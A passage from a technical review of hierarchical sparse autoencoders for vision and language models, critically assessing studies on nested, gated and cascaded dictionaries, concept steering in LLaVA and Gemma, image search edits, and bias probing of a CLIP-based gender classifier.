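Muchane and colleagues also use a form of the Matryoshka idea in their loss. They add a term, with a weight of 0.1, for the error that remains when the parents reconstruct the input without their children. This works much like a nested dictionary with two sizes and has a similar purpose. Without it, a parent could end up only turning its children on and off, with no meaning of its own.

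### Gated children for image concepts

In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) applied the gated design to a concept embedding model rather than directly to CLIP's embeddings. This model is an image classifier that also learns to predict human-labelled concepts, such as "contains fruit". It converts the output of CLIP ViT-L/14 into a vector of 16 numbers for each labelled concept. They then used the gated autoencoder to look for finer concepts inside these vectors, for example apples within fruit and red apples within apples. Finally, they used the autoencoder's latents as labels to train a new classifier with a deeper tree of concepts.

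The autoencoder has 4,096 parents, of which 32 are active, and each parent has 512 children, of which 16 are active. Up to 512 of the roughly two million children can therefore be active at once to describe a vector of 16 numbers, so sparsity can hardly be what makes these latents meaningful. The loss is plain reconstruction error, without the extra term for the parents.

To check the results, Hill and colleagues held back some human labels during training and matched each to the discovered concept that predicted it best. They measured how well a concept predicted a label with ROC-AUC, the probability that a random image with the labeled concept scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and they required more than 0.7 for a match. The table compares the new classifier with an earlier one by the same group, which uses a flat autoencoder and adds only one level.

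| Data set | Flat autoencoder | Gated autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD (sums of handwritten digits) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| SHAPES (simple shapes) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| PseudoKitchens-2 (rendered kitchen scenes) | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Only PseudoKitchens-2, which Hill and colleagues made for this purpose, has human labels for the second level of discovered concepts. It includes five variants of apple, five of potato and three of pepper. Most variants matched a discovered concept in every run, with an average score of 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the ingredients. This is a good result for concepts that nobody labelled during training. The test also compares the discovered levels with known ones, which few experiments on vision models do.

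Still, it covers at most 13 concepts in synthetic images. The averages leave out concepts without a match. They also include no score for the variants under the flat autoencoder, so the gate may not have been necessary. The classifier has to name the dish, and in this data set apple crumble always uses the third variant of apple, while the salad with peppers and potatoes uses only the other four. A latent that detected crumble would therefore get some credit for detecting that variant of apple.

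Hill and colleagues also tested whether correcting a discovered concept by hand improves the classifier's answer. It often did, but some corrections had no effect or lowered accuracy, particularly in PseudoKitchens-2. They suspect that errors or biases in the discovered labels are the cause. Accuracy with the extra level was never more than one percentage point below that of the shallower classifier.

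### An autoencoder trained on another's dictionary

In a cascade, the second level never receives an image. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, train two autoencoders together. The first is an ordinary one with 20,000 latents, six of them active at a time, and it reconstructs the internal vectors of a multimodal language model. Its decoder directions have the same length as those vectors, so they can serve as data for the second autoencoder, which has 10,000 latents and reconstructs each direction from two active ones. Leaving out the sparsity penalties, the combined loss is

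loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² over inputs + α × average of ‖dⱼ − d̂ⱼ‖² over first-level latents

Here d̂ⱼ is the second autoencoder's reconstruction of dⱼ, and α sets the weight of the second level. The parent of a first-level latent is the second-level latent that its direction activates most. Suppose the truck latent has the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), the jeep latent has (0.8, 0, 0.6), and a second-level latent responds to the first coordinate. If both directions activate that second-level latent more than any other, truck and jeep become siblings under a parent that a person might call "vehicle".

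Because of the joint training, the second term also moves the first-level directions. It can make them easier to compress by pulling siblings together.

A simpler plan would be to train the second autoencoder on the first one's activations. Zhao and colleagues prove, essentially by counting, that this fails under certain conditions. There are about 9 × 10²² ways to choose six of the first autoencoder's 20,000 latents, but only about 5 × 10⁷ ways to choose two of the second's 10,000. Varying the strengths of those two can't make up the difference. But the proof assumes that the second autoencoder must reconstruct every possible combination, and real images produce only a tiny fraction of them.

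### Does reusing a prefix blur meanings?

Zhao and colleagues also argue against nested dictionaries. If a latent in the smallest dictionary captures what they call a nuisance direction, the mistake is present at every level. A nuisance direction, such as one for a white background, helps reconstruction but has no useful meaning.

Their proof uses a simplified model in which all decoder directions are perpendicular and of length 1. The first m directions span a subspace U, and the reconstruction is the projection of the input onto U. An ideal subspace M, also with m dimensions, contains the meanings that this level should capture. With P for the matrix that projects onto a subspace, the mismatch is

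‖P_U − P_M‖² = 2m − 2 × trace(P_U P_M)

The trace measures how much the two subspaces overlap. Suppose the first level should contain animal, and the second animal and vehicle. A dictionary that learns background first and animal second has a mismatch of 2 at the first level, where nothing overlaps, and 4 − 2 = 2 at the second, where only animal overlaps. The total is 4, but it would be 2 if the dictionary learned animal first and background second. In general, a nuisance direction adds at least 2 for every dictionary that contains it, so one that appears in the smallest of five dictionaries adds at least 10.

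Much of this difference comes from counting the same mistake several times. When Zhao and colleagues divide by the number of repeats, the penalty for each nuisance direction is exactly 2. In the cascade, the penalty for giving a latent the wrong parent is at most 2. The theorem therefore shows only that the cascade is no worse than the nested dictionary when it makes no more mistakes. A single bad parent could break that condition. The largest parent in one of their trained cascades had 763 children, so if it stood for a white background, it could account for 763 wrong assignments.

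Within the simplified model, the problem comes from selecting directions by reconstruction error, not from sharing them between dictionaries. The m-dimensional subspace with the lowest projection error is spanned by the m perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. These subspaces are nested automatically, because the best two directions include the best one. Five separately trained dictionaries that shared nothing would therefore all contain the white background if it varied enough.

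Real autoencoders differ from this model in ways that could help or hurt a nested dictionary. A projection uses all its directions for every input, whereas a real background latent is zero on pictures without that background, which limits the damage it can do. But real decoder directions overlap, and separately trained dictionaries of different sizes don't nest. Later latents in a nested dictionary could then have to compensate for a bad early one, which separate training would avoid. The proof doesn't cover this case, and Zhao and colleagues say it is not a general claim about trained autoencoders. A more direct test would be to train nested and separate dictionaries of the same sizes and compare their latents.

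### The cascade against nested dictionaries

Zhao and colleagues compared the two designs on three multimodal language models. They used vectors from the vision encoder for Qwen3-VL and Gemma-3, and vectors from a late layer of the language model for LLaVA. They summarized each first-level latent by the average embedding of the images that activate it, weighted by activation. A parent's coherence score is the average cosine similarity between its children's summaries. Each cell gives the average score over parents, first for the cascade and then for the nested dictionary.

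| Model | Color | ImageNet | COCO | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.78 / 0.58 | 0.98 / 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.59 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.70 | 0.91 / 0.87 |
| LLaVA | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.75 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.76 |

The cascade scores higher on coherence in all 12 cells before rounding. At equal sparsity the two reconstruct about equally well, so the cascade's higher coherence doesn't come at the expense of accuracy.

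But a high score doesn't necessarily mean the hierarchy is good. On ImageNet with Qwen3-VL, the median parent in the cascade scores 0.9999, which means its children have practically the same average image. Trucks and jeeps look different, so latents for them should score noticeably below 1. Scores this high suggest duplicates, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't penalise them. Latents that fire on a random mixture of many images would also score close to 1, because their averages would all be near that of the whole data set.

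The joint training may encourage duplicates. When Zhao and colleagues stopped the second level from changing the first-level directions, the median fell from 0.9999 to 0.70 and the mean from 0.78 to 0.63. They interpret this as evidence that the second level should shape the first, but the same drop would occur if the loss had been making siblings nearly identical. Of the 162 parents with at least two children, half had four or fewer, and each of these counts as much in the average as the parent with 763 children.

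The designs also assign parents differently, the cascade by decoder direction and the nested dictionary by joint activity. As a control, Zhao and colleagues clustered every autoencoder's latents by decoder direction, using the same algorithm. The cascade still led in all four settings, with scores from 0.70 to 0.93. On ImageNet with Qwen3-VL, the nested dictionary fell to 0.18. But this control favours the cascade, whose training makes its directions easy to group. Later directions in a nested dictionary are often residual, like the one for baked potato in CFM, so clustering by direction can separate latents with related meanings.

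Zhao and colleagues ran a steering test on Qwen3-VL that does not use the coherence score. For each of ten parents from the cascade, they set all the children to three times their typical strength, or to the negative of that value to suppress the concept. They then asked language models whether the resulting captions expressed the concept.

| Latents changed | Concept inserted | Concept suppressed |
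|---|---|---|
| Matched group in the nested dictionary | 40.9% | 23.6% |
| Best single child in the cascade | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| All children of the parent in the cascade | 71.0% | 40.1% |

Changing the whole group works better than changing one child, which is decent evidence that the groups are useful for steering. But more than half of the advantage over the nested dictionary appears with a single latent, so that part can't come from the hierarchy. The ten concepts also came from the cascade, and were matched to the nested dictionary's closest latents. The nested dictionary had two groups, of 20,000 and 10,000 latents. If the larger group came first, as the listed order suggests, two thirds of the dictionary counted as coarse, and training put little pressure on those latents to be general.

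### What is built in and what training has to supply

| Design | Guaranteed by construction | Left to training |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | Another step never raises the error, and the residual is perpendicular to the direction just subtracted | Whether the dictionary has levels at all, and whether parents are perpendicular to children |
| Gated children | A child never fires without its parent, and has only one parent | Whether the parent is a broader concept and the child a refinement of it |
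| Cascade | Each first-level latent that activates the second level gets a parent, based on its direction | Whether siblings are related but distinct, and whether the parent describes what they share |

Only the gate guarantees anything about which latents fire together. Under the formula that Wittenmayer and colleagues used for their concept graph, every gated child would have a link value of 1 with its parent, even if the pair were meaningless. The formula therefore can't be used to test a gated autoencoder for hierarchy, though it can be used on other autoencoders. The gate also rules out some relations that the concept graph allows. For example, "military vehicle" has two parents in the graph, so a gated autoencoder would have to learn a separate copy of that latent under each parent.

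## Steering a multimodal model and testing a gender classifier

If a latent represents pencils, raising its activation should make a model respond as if the picture contained pencils. Researchers have used such edits to change what multimodal models write about a picture, to redirect an image search and to look for bias in a gender classifier. The edits often work, but the experiments below all used nested autoencoders without comparing them to flat ones, so they give little evidence that the hierarchy helped.

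### The edit

The procedure is nearly the same in every case:

1. Encode the embedding x to get the activations z.
2. Replace one activation, zᵢ, with a chosen value α and leave the others alone.
3. Decode, and pass the result to whatever would normally have received x.

The decoder adds up one contribution per latent, so the result is

x̂ + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

An edit therefore adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the reconstruction, whichever design produced the dictionary. Setting α to zero removes the latent's contribution. A negative α moves the embedding in the opposite direction, which never happens on ordinary images because ReLU prevents negative activations.

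A hierarchy can help if nested training gives the latent a cleaner direction, or if links between latents show which others should change with it.

The third step also replaces x with its reconstruction, which loses some detail even if nobody changes a latent. A researcher can account for this loss by comparing the edited output with the output from an unedited reconstruction, or avoid the loss by adding (α − zᵢ)dᵢ to the original x.

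### Inserting a concept into LLaVA

Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5-7b in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. LLaVA passes CLIP's patch embeddings through a small projection to the language model Vicuna. They inserted an autoencoder between CLIP and the projection and left LLaVA's weights unchanged. For each edit, they set one latent to the same value in every patch embedding, which adds the latent's concept to the whole picture.

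The autoencoder has 65,536 latents, 64 times the number of neurons in the CLIP layer. Its dictionary is nested, with sizes of 4,096, 12,288, 28,672 and the full 65,536, and about 20 latents are active per embedding. It was trained on two randomly chosen embeddings from each ImageNet image.

In the first demonstration, Pach and colleagues gave LLaVA a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. Without steering, it wrote a love poem that mentioned the colour white. As they raised the value of a latent for pencils, the poem took on attributes of pencils, and at the highest values it was only about pencils. They got similar results when they asked for titles of scientific articles and raised latents for polka dots, shipwrecks and rainbows.

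In a larger test, the researchers set one latent at a time to 100 and asked LLaVA to describe an image in exactly one word. They then measured the CLIP similarity between the answer and the 16 images that most strongly activate that latent.

| | White image, first 1,000 latents | 1,000 ImageNet images, first 10 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Without steering | 0.212 | 0.211 |
| With steering | 0.259 | 0.263 |

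For reference, ImageNet images have an average similarity of 0.283 to their own class names and 0.185 to random class names. The gain from steering is 48% of the range between these values for the white image and 53% for the ImageNet images. Pach and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 22% "when considering the range" between the values, but 22% is the gain relative to the unsteered score on the white image (0.047 / 0.212), so the result is stronger than their wording suggests.

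The gain is also unlikely to come from LLaVA naming random objects, because a random class name scores about 0.185, lower than the answers without steering. The answers must have moved towards the particular concept, at least on average. The scores vary more with steering than without it, though, so the edit may have worked much better for some latents than for others. Latents also differ in how strongly they normally fire, so a fixed value of 100 may be too much for one and too little for another.

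The test drew its latents from the first 1,000 in the dictionary. If the numbering follows the nesting, these all belong to the smallest nested dictionary, which is supposed to hold the most general latents. In that case, the test can't show whether latents from the later levels, which make up fifteen sixteenths of the dictionary, work as well. The pencil latent, number 39, would also be in the smallest dictionary, even though pencils are a narrow concept. With 4,096 latents, that dictionary has plenty of room for narrow concepts.

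Another limitation is that the score covers only one-word answers, so it can't measure whether a longer description would still be accurate about everything else in the picture. This matters for anyone who wants to add or remove a single concept.

### Suppressing a knife and a laptop

To suppress a concept, Pach and colleagues set its latent to a negative value. They show the results for two photographs, one of a cutting board with knives and strawberries and the other of a laptop beside a holder full of pencils. At moderately negative values, LLaVA described the knives as wooden utensils and the laptop as a computer monitor. At more negative values, LLaVA left out the knives and the laptop but still described the board, the strawberries and the pencil holder.

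The intermediate answers name something close to the original object. The edit may have removed what distinguishes a knife from other utensils and left a more general latent in place, which is how suppression should work in a good hierarchy. But the language model may instead have produced the most likely answer from a damaged embedding. Checking which explanation is right would require looking at which other latents were active.

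Pach and colleagues suggest that suppression could filter out harmful content before it reaches the language model. They support this with two photographs, which are very weak evidence, and report no success rate for suppression. A filter would have to work on nearly every image, including those where the object is small, partly hidden or drawn in an unusual style.

### Removing objects from captions

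Wittenmayer and colleagues measured suppression on many more images with CFM, their nested dictionary for CLIP's patch embeddings. They fed the reconstructed embeddings of an image's 196 patches through a small two-layer network into Gemma-2, a language model with two billion parameters. They trained this network on synthetic captions for 13,000 steps and then trained it together with Gemma for another 17,000, keeping CLIP and the autoencoder fixed.

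Gemma learned to write captions from CFM's reconstructions, whereas the language model in the LLaVA experiment had never received reconstructed embeddings, so the loss of detail should affect Gemma less. But the result doesn't show that CFM can steer a language model that someone else has already trained.

In one example image, Wittenmayer and colleagues could remove either a cake or a drink from the caption while keeping the other. For the larger test, they took 80 images for each object category in COCO and tried to remove that object from the caption. Google's Gemini chose which latents to edit by searching the names of the active ones for relevant matches. The researchers counted only images whose original caption mentioned the object, and checked the new captions by matching words and by using a different language model as a judge.

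The baseline steered along CLIP's own direction for the object's name, without using the autoencoder's latents.

| Object to remove | CFM | CLIP's direction for the word |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 76.9% | 6.2% |
| Cat | 78.0% | 18.6% |
| Fork | 24% | 61.9% |

Averaged over all images, CFM's success rate was 5 percentage points higher. This gain is small compared with the differences between categories, so CFM's advantage depends heavily on the object. For forks, the plain word direction works much better.

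Some of CFM's latent names are poor, which may explain some of the failures. Gemini could choose a latent only if its name suggested the object, so it would miss a latent that responds cleanly to forks but is named "kitchen". Choosing latents from their top images instead would show whether the names or the directions are at fault.

The comparison may also favour CFM because the success rate depends only on whether the object has gone. If Gemini chose several latents for one object, the edit could remove more of the embedding than a single word direction would, and a caption that had lost the cat and everything else would still count as a success. The example with the cake and the drink shows that CFM can be selective, but establishing that it usually is would require measuring how often the other objects remain in the caption.

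### A search for a German police car

Zaigrajew and colleagues applied the same kind of edit to image search. They used a photograph of an Irish police vehicle as the query and searched the ImageNet validation images for those with the nearest embeddings. Their nested-sparsity autoencoder, with 6,144 latents and reverse weighting, has a latent named "germany".

This latent had an activation of 0.3 on the query. Zaigrajew and colleagues raised it to 20 and then to 30, decoded the result and searched again. The original photograph remained the closest match, though its distance grew. The second-closest match changed to a German police vehicle. Before the edit, it had been a British one according to the figure caption, or an Irish one according to the main text.

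The edits are very large. A typical training embedding has a length of about 27.7, and a decoder direction has a length of 1. Raising the latent from 0.3 to 20 adds a vector 71% as long as a typical embedding, and raising it to 30 adds one slightly longer than the embedding. Real images almost never produce such high activations. Only 21 of this autoencoder's roughly 50 million activations on the validation images were above 15.

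The search shows that the direction is related to Germany and that an image can keep its other properties even after a very large edit. It doesn't show that the latent allows fine control within its normal range. The edit may have had to be so large because it left the Irish part of the embedding in place. The dictionary also has a latent named "ireland", and lowering it while raising "germany" might work at more ordinary values.

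This is also only one query. Testing the method would take a few hundred, with a count of how often the new match had the requested property and kept the old ones. A simple baseline would be to add CLIP's text embedding of "Germany" to the query, which needs no autoencoder.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also searched by activations instead of embeddings, looking for the images whose activations had the smallest total absolute difference from the query's. For the Irish vehicle, the closest match was the same as with CLIP embeddings, and the second showed the same type of vehicle from another angle. The advantage is that a user can list the latents two images share. The strongest latents in both matches largely overlapped with those of the query.

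### Three latents and a gender classifier

The bias experiment uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier to predict gender, labeled 1 for female and 0 for male, from CLIP embeddings. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.99.

Before editing anything, they plotted the activations of six latents on CelebA faces against the classifier's predictions. The latents were named "bearded", "blondes", "black", "hair", "glasses" and "ginger". Three had significant associations. "Bearded" was associated with male predictions, "blondes" with female ones, and "glasses" modestly with male ones. The CelebA faces that most strongly activate these three latents match their names.

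Zaigrajew and colleagues then raised each of the three latents in turn for one female and one male face. The predictions moved in the directions expected from the plots. The probabilities levelled off as the edits grew, and the researchers write that these plateaus help to quantify how strongly the classifier associates each concept with gender.

That interpretation is doubtful, because a plateau can have a much simpler cause. A classifier with one layer computes a weighted sum of the embedding, called the logit, and converts it into a probability:

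logit = w · x + c

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

Raising latent i by t adds t × (w · dᵢ) to the logit. The logit shifts by the same amount per unit for every face and every size of edit, even as the probability levels off near 0 or 1.

Suppose a face has a logit of 4, which means a 98% probability of being female. The table shows what happens with two latents, one five times as strongly associated with men as the other.

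| Increase in the latent | Shift of −0.5 per unit | Shift of −0.1 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 27% | 95% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 88% |
| 100 | 0% | 0.2% |

Both curves end at the same plateau, so its height doesn't measure the association. The size of edit needed to reach it depends on where the face started as well as on the latent. A latent associated with women would barely change this face, which can only move from 98% towards 100%. That is a good reason to include a male face, but the male face isn't independent evidence, because the shift per unit is the same for both faces.

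### If the embedding is rescaled

The calculation changes if the researchers rescale each edited embedding to a fixed length before classifying it. Zaigrajew and colleagues mention that people commonly normalise CLIP embeddings this way, but they don't state whether they did so here. With rescaling, a very large edit leaves little of the original face in the embedding, which points almost entirely along dᵢ. The logit then approaches a finite limit, which can correspond to any probability.

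For example, suppose that c is zero, the decoder direction dᵢ is perpendicular to the face's embedding, and the embedding has length 28. The face again has a logit of 4, and a vector of the same length along dᵢ would have a logit of −2.

| Increase in the latent | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 28 | 88% | 80% |
| 84 | 12% | 35% |
| 280 | 0% | 17% |
| No limit | 0% | 12% |

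With rescaling, the plateau at 12% is informative because it is the classifier's prediction for the decoder direction alone. Zaigrajew and colleagues would then be right that its height is related to the association. A plateau well away from 0% and 100% would suggest rescaling, but one at either extreme could occur with or without it.

In both cases, the product w · dᵢ is a more direct measure. It gives the shift per unit, and a single matrix multiplication computes it for all 6,144 latents without editing any faces. Multiplying it by a latent's typical activation on CelebA gives the size of the effect on ordinary portraits. This would also find associations that nobody thought to check, instead of testing three that the researchers had already picked.

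### Bias in the classifier or correlation in CLIP

Even an exact value of w · dᵢ isn't enough to determine where an association comes from. Beards and men appear together in CLIP's training data, so the decoder direction for "bearded" may contain part of a direction for men. Raising the latent would then make the embedding more male in general, and the gender classifier's output would still change even if it didn't rely on beards.

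In a two-dimensional example of the problem, the first coordinate represents all signs of being a man other than a beard, and the second represents the beard. The classifier has weights (−1, 0), so the beard coordinate doesn't affect its output. If the decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8), raising "bearded" by 10 still lowers the logit by 6. For a face with an initial logit of 4, the predicted probability of being female falls from 98% to 12%.

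The fix is to remove the part of the decoder direction that encodes gender and measure the shift again. In the example, this leaves (0, 0.8), and the shift is zero. With real embeddings, the gender direction has to be estimated from data, for instance as the difference between the average embeddings of men without glasses and women without glasses. The direction shouldn't come from the classifier's own weights, because removing it would then give a shift of zero for every latent. If the "glasses" latent still shifted the prediction after this correction, the classifier would be using the glasses.

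An association may not be a harmful bias. A beard is strong evidence about gender, and an accurate classifier should probably use it. Relying on glasses is more troubling because it could lead to more errors for women who wear them. CelebA's labels include eyeglasses and hair colour, so one can check this without an autoencoder. If the classifier mistook women with glasses for men more often than it did women without them, that would be evidence of a practical problem. With an F1 score of 0.99, the overall error rate must be low, but the errors could still be concentrated in one group.

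The autoencoder is more useful where no such labels exist. People can use it to form a hypothesis about how an unannotated property affects a classifier, then label that property in a few hundred images and test the hypothesis. The three latents in this experiment show that at least some hypotheses generated this way are plausible.

Zaigrajew and colleagues used their edits to find the classifier's associations but did not try to remove those associations. Setting the "glasses" latent to zero on every face subtracts zᵢ × (w · dᵢ) from the logit, but other latents may also respond to glasses, and a classifier retrained on the edited embeddings could learn to rely on them instead. The decoder direction may also contain part of the gender signal, in which case the edit would lower accuracy on faces where glasses had caused no error. A convincing test of removal would compare error rates for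 men and women, with and without glasses, before and after the edit.

### Would a flat autoencoder do as well?

| Experiment | Autoencoder | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting concepts into LLaVA | Nested dictionary | Answers without steering |
| Suppressing concepts in LLaVA | Nested dictionary | Descriptions without steering |
| Removing objects from captions | Nested dictionary | CLIP's direction for the word |
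| Image search | Nested sparsity | Unedited query |
| Gender classifier | Nested sparsity | Unedited faces |

These comparisons show that decoder directions can steer a model and that, for captions, they can do so slightly better on average than word directions. None of the comparisons is with a flat autoencoder, so they don't show whether nesting improved the directions.

Some evidence suggests that nested and flat dictionaries would differ only slightly here. On CLIP's final output, the two had the same average monosemanticity score at the relative width that Pach and colleagues used for steering. The flat and nested versions of CFM were almost equal at classification and segmentation, though that comparison didn't include captions. For the image search and the gender test, a flat TopK autoencoder with k = 64 would have provided more named latents to edit.

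Only one steering experiment, Zhao and colleagues' test on Qwen3-VL, compares a nested dictionary with another sparse autoencoder. Its concepts came from the cascade, so it is hard to judge the nesting from the results.

A fair comparison would train a flat BatchTopK autoencoder on the same embeddings and find pairs of latents, one from each dictionary, with similar top images. The edits should be multiples of each latent's normal strength, because a fixed value such as 100 can be a large change in one dictionary and a small one in the other. The comparison would then measure how often the concept appears or disappears when the edits do equal damage to the rest of the description.

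### Editing a parent

The clearest use for a hierarchy would be choosing how broad an edit is, such as suppressing all animals with one change or suppressing only dogs. The experiments on LLaVA, image search and gender didn't test this. Suppressing a whole category would require more than finding the parent latent and setting it to zero.

Setting a parent latent to zero leaves its child latents active. Suppose an embedding is 2 × animal + 3 × dog. Setting the animal latent to zero leaves 3 × dog, and a language model that receives this will probably still write about a dog. To remove the animal, one also has to set every active latent below "animal" to zero, including "dog".

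Absorption makes this worse. If the dog direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), it already contains part of the animal direction, and the embedding is (3.8, 2.4, 0). Setting the animal latent to zero lowers the first coordinate only to 1.8, so almost half of the animal content remains. Lowering that coordinate to zero would require an activation of −1.8, which may be one reason negative values are useful for suppression. Soft absorption also makes the parent's activation a poor guide to how large the edit should be.

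Insertion has the opposite problem, because later directions in a nested dictionary often encode only what earlier ones leave out. Raising CFM's baked potato latent on a white image would therefore add the baked quality but not the potato. The researcher would also have to raise the parent latent, keeping the two in about the same proportion as on real images. The gated design of Muchane and colleagues enforces part of this automatically.

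All of this depends on correct links. One could collect every latent below "motor car" in CFM's concept graph, but the language model used to check a sample of the graph's links confirmed only 30% of them. Removing everything below a parent could therefore remove many unrelated concepts. Even correct links can remove too much, since suppressing cars would also remove "military vehicle" and with it some of a picture's military content.

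Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing a parent-level edit when they changed all of a parent's children together, which worked better than changing the best single child. A fuller test would edit the parent alone, one child alone, and the parent with all its children, and check whether the description changed at the intended level. For example, the caption should still mention an animal after an edit to the dog latent. After an edit to the whole group, it should still mention the lawn but no dog or other animal.

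## Whether coarse-to-fine structure is clearer in vision than in language

It is not yet known whether the same autoencoder, given the same tests, yields deeper or more coherent hierarchies on vision embeddings than on language-model activations. None of the vision studies above or the language studies below makes that comparison. Grandien and colleagues tested several autoencoder designs on images only and leave other kinds of data to future work. Hierarchies can seem clearer in vision because a latent for birds with roosters and hens beneath it is convincing at a glance, whereas many latents in language models respond to things like a first letter or a punctuation mark. Several features of the existing experiments could also make vision look better even if its hierarchies were no deeper or more coherent.

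### Nested dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B

Bussmann and colleagues trained their nested dictionary on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with one vector for each token (a word or a piece of one). To measure absorption, they used classifiers on the raw activations to detect whether a token starts with a given letter, such as E, and found the latents that carry the same information. They then counted how often those latents stayed off on a token like "Elephant" because a latent for that particular token activated instead.

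| With 40 active latents on average | Nested dictionary | Flat BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |

The nested dictionary reconstructs slightly worse and takes about 50% longer to train. On 35 classification tasks, covering subjects such as professions and sentiment, its best single latent beat the flat dictionary's at every budget, but against all six alternative designs it came first only at the smaller budgets.

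The effect on absorption is far larger than any benefit of nesting on CLIP, where the average monosemanticity score rose by a few hundredths, but the two results measure different things. First letters have exact labels, and absorption is severe there, so there is a lot of room for nesting to help. An equivalent test on images would count how often a latent for animals fails to activate on pictures of dogs. Spelling is also an odd kind of hierarchy, since "starts with E" is more general than "Elephant" but isn't a broader concept the way "animal" is.

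An example closer to the birds and roosters comes from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, Bussmann and colleagues found one that fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a flat dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A nested dictionary of 25,000 kept the broad latent alongside separate ones for Lily and Sue. This two-level hierarchy is sensible, but it is a single hand-picked example.

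### A forest of latents

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, build parent–child links into training. They train four autoencoders side by side on the same activations, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Every 5,000 training steps, each latent in a larger autoencoder gets a parent in the next smaller one, chosen by the similarity of their encoder weights. An extra loss term then pulls each parent's contribution towards the sum of its children's:

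‖z_p d_p − the sum of z_c d_c over all children c‖²

During training, they also randomly swap some parents' contributions for those of their children, so that the two become interchangeable.

Some of the resulting trees look as natural as those from images. A latent for time has children for daily and longer timescales, and the daily latent has its own children for "today" and "tonight", for "day", and for parts of the day. Other trees mix meaning with wording. Under a latent for scientific disciplines, one child responds to the word "science" and another to names such as biology and physics.

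To test the links, Luo and colleagues measured how often a parent fires when its child does, and the reverse. They compared the results with a baseline of separately trained autoencoders, linked afterwards by the same rule.

| Activations | Parent fires, given the child: forest | Baseline | Child fires, given the parent: forest | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.752 | 0.651 | 0.403 | 0.331 |
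| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.769 | 0.662 | 0.432 | 0.343 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.800 | 0.729 | 0.461 | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.347 | 0.309 | 0.197 | 0.179 |

Joint training helps in every row, but at layer 13 of Gemma the parent is still off in 23% of the cases where its child is on, and in Qwen in about 65%. This difference between the two models is about four times the difference between the forest and its baseline at Gemma's layer 13. Because two language models can differ this much, we would learn very little about vision and language in general by comparing one vision encoder with one language model.

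The forest has four levels because Luo and colleagues trained four autoencoders, so its depth isn't a finding about language. They also decided in advance to leave out the 20% of latents with the weakest matches. This probably raises the average quality of the links, since parents and children agreed less when every latent was forced into the forest.

The forest also keeps parents and children in separate autoencoders, each with its own budget of about 50 active latents. An active child therefore doesn't take a slot its parent needs, which may make the forest's task easier than that of the single dictionaries trained on CLIP. Absorption within each autoencoder fell too, from 0.156 to 0.078 at the largest size. These scores are on a different scale from the one Bussmann and colleagues used.

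### Embeddings of whole documents

The forest and the nested dictionary describe single tokens, while most of the experiments on CLIP and DINOv2 describe whole images, so embeddings of whole documents are a closer match. In an early study of such embeddings, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Ye and colleagues trained flat TopK autoencoders on OpenAI embeddings of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts, with one 1,536-dimensional vector per abstract.

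For each feature family, they compared how often the parent fires together with its children and how often the children fire together. A high ratio is what one would expect of a general topic with separate subtopics. These are the median ratios:

| Autoencoder | Astronomy | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 latents, 16 active | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| 6,144 latents, 32 active | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| 9,216 latents, 64 active | 6.9 | 1.2 |

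The embedding model and the autoencoder design are the same in both columns, yet the ratio is three to six times higher for astronomy. Perhaps astronomy divides more neatly into subjects, or machine-learning abstracts more often combine several topics. Either way, the choice of documents strongly affects the ratio, so anyone comparing nature photographs with general web text could easily mistake a difference in subject matter for a difference between vision and language.

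The families also cover a favourable selection of latents, because O'Neill and colleagues included only those whose activity a language model could predict well from a written label. Depending on the data and the autoencoder, 23% to 41% of latents were in a family that passed the same kind of test.

*Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024), a workshop version of the work, reports higher interpretability scores for autoencoders trained on text embeddings than for those trained on language-model activations. Both the embeddings and the activations come from text, so images aren't needed to explain the gain. The narrow subject matter and the use of whole documents may both have contributed. If whole documents give clearer latents than tokens do, then an advantage of whole images over tokens is not evidence that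 structure is clearer in vision than in language.

### Each study defines a parent differently

Later studies of language models have replaced the early families with other structures, each with its own definition of a parent.

| Study | Input | Rule for linking a parent and a child |
|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | Abstracts | They fire together on more than 10% of one latent's documents, and the link is among the strongest |
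| Luo and colleagues | Tokens | The parent has the most similar encoder weights in the next smaller autoencoder |
| Wittenmayer and colleagues | Image patches | The parent is active for at least 75% of the child's total activation |
| Grandien and colleagues | Whole images and patches | The same, with a threshold of 90% |

The last rule keeps only links whose parent is nearly always active when the child is. Luo and colleagues chose links by their weights and measured activity afterwards, so their links could score low. Comparing their 0.77 with a figure above 0.9 from an image graph would make vision look better purely because the researchers chose links differently.

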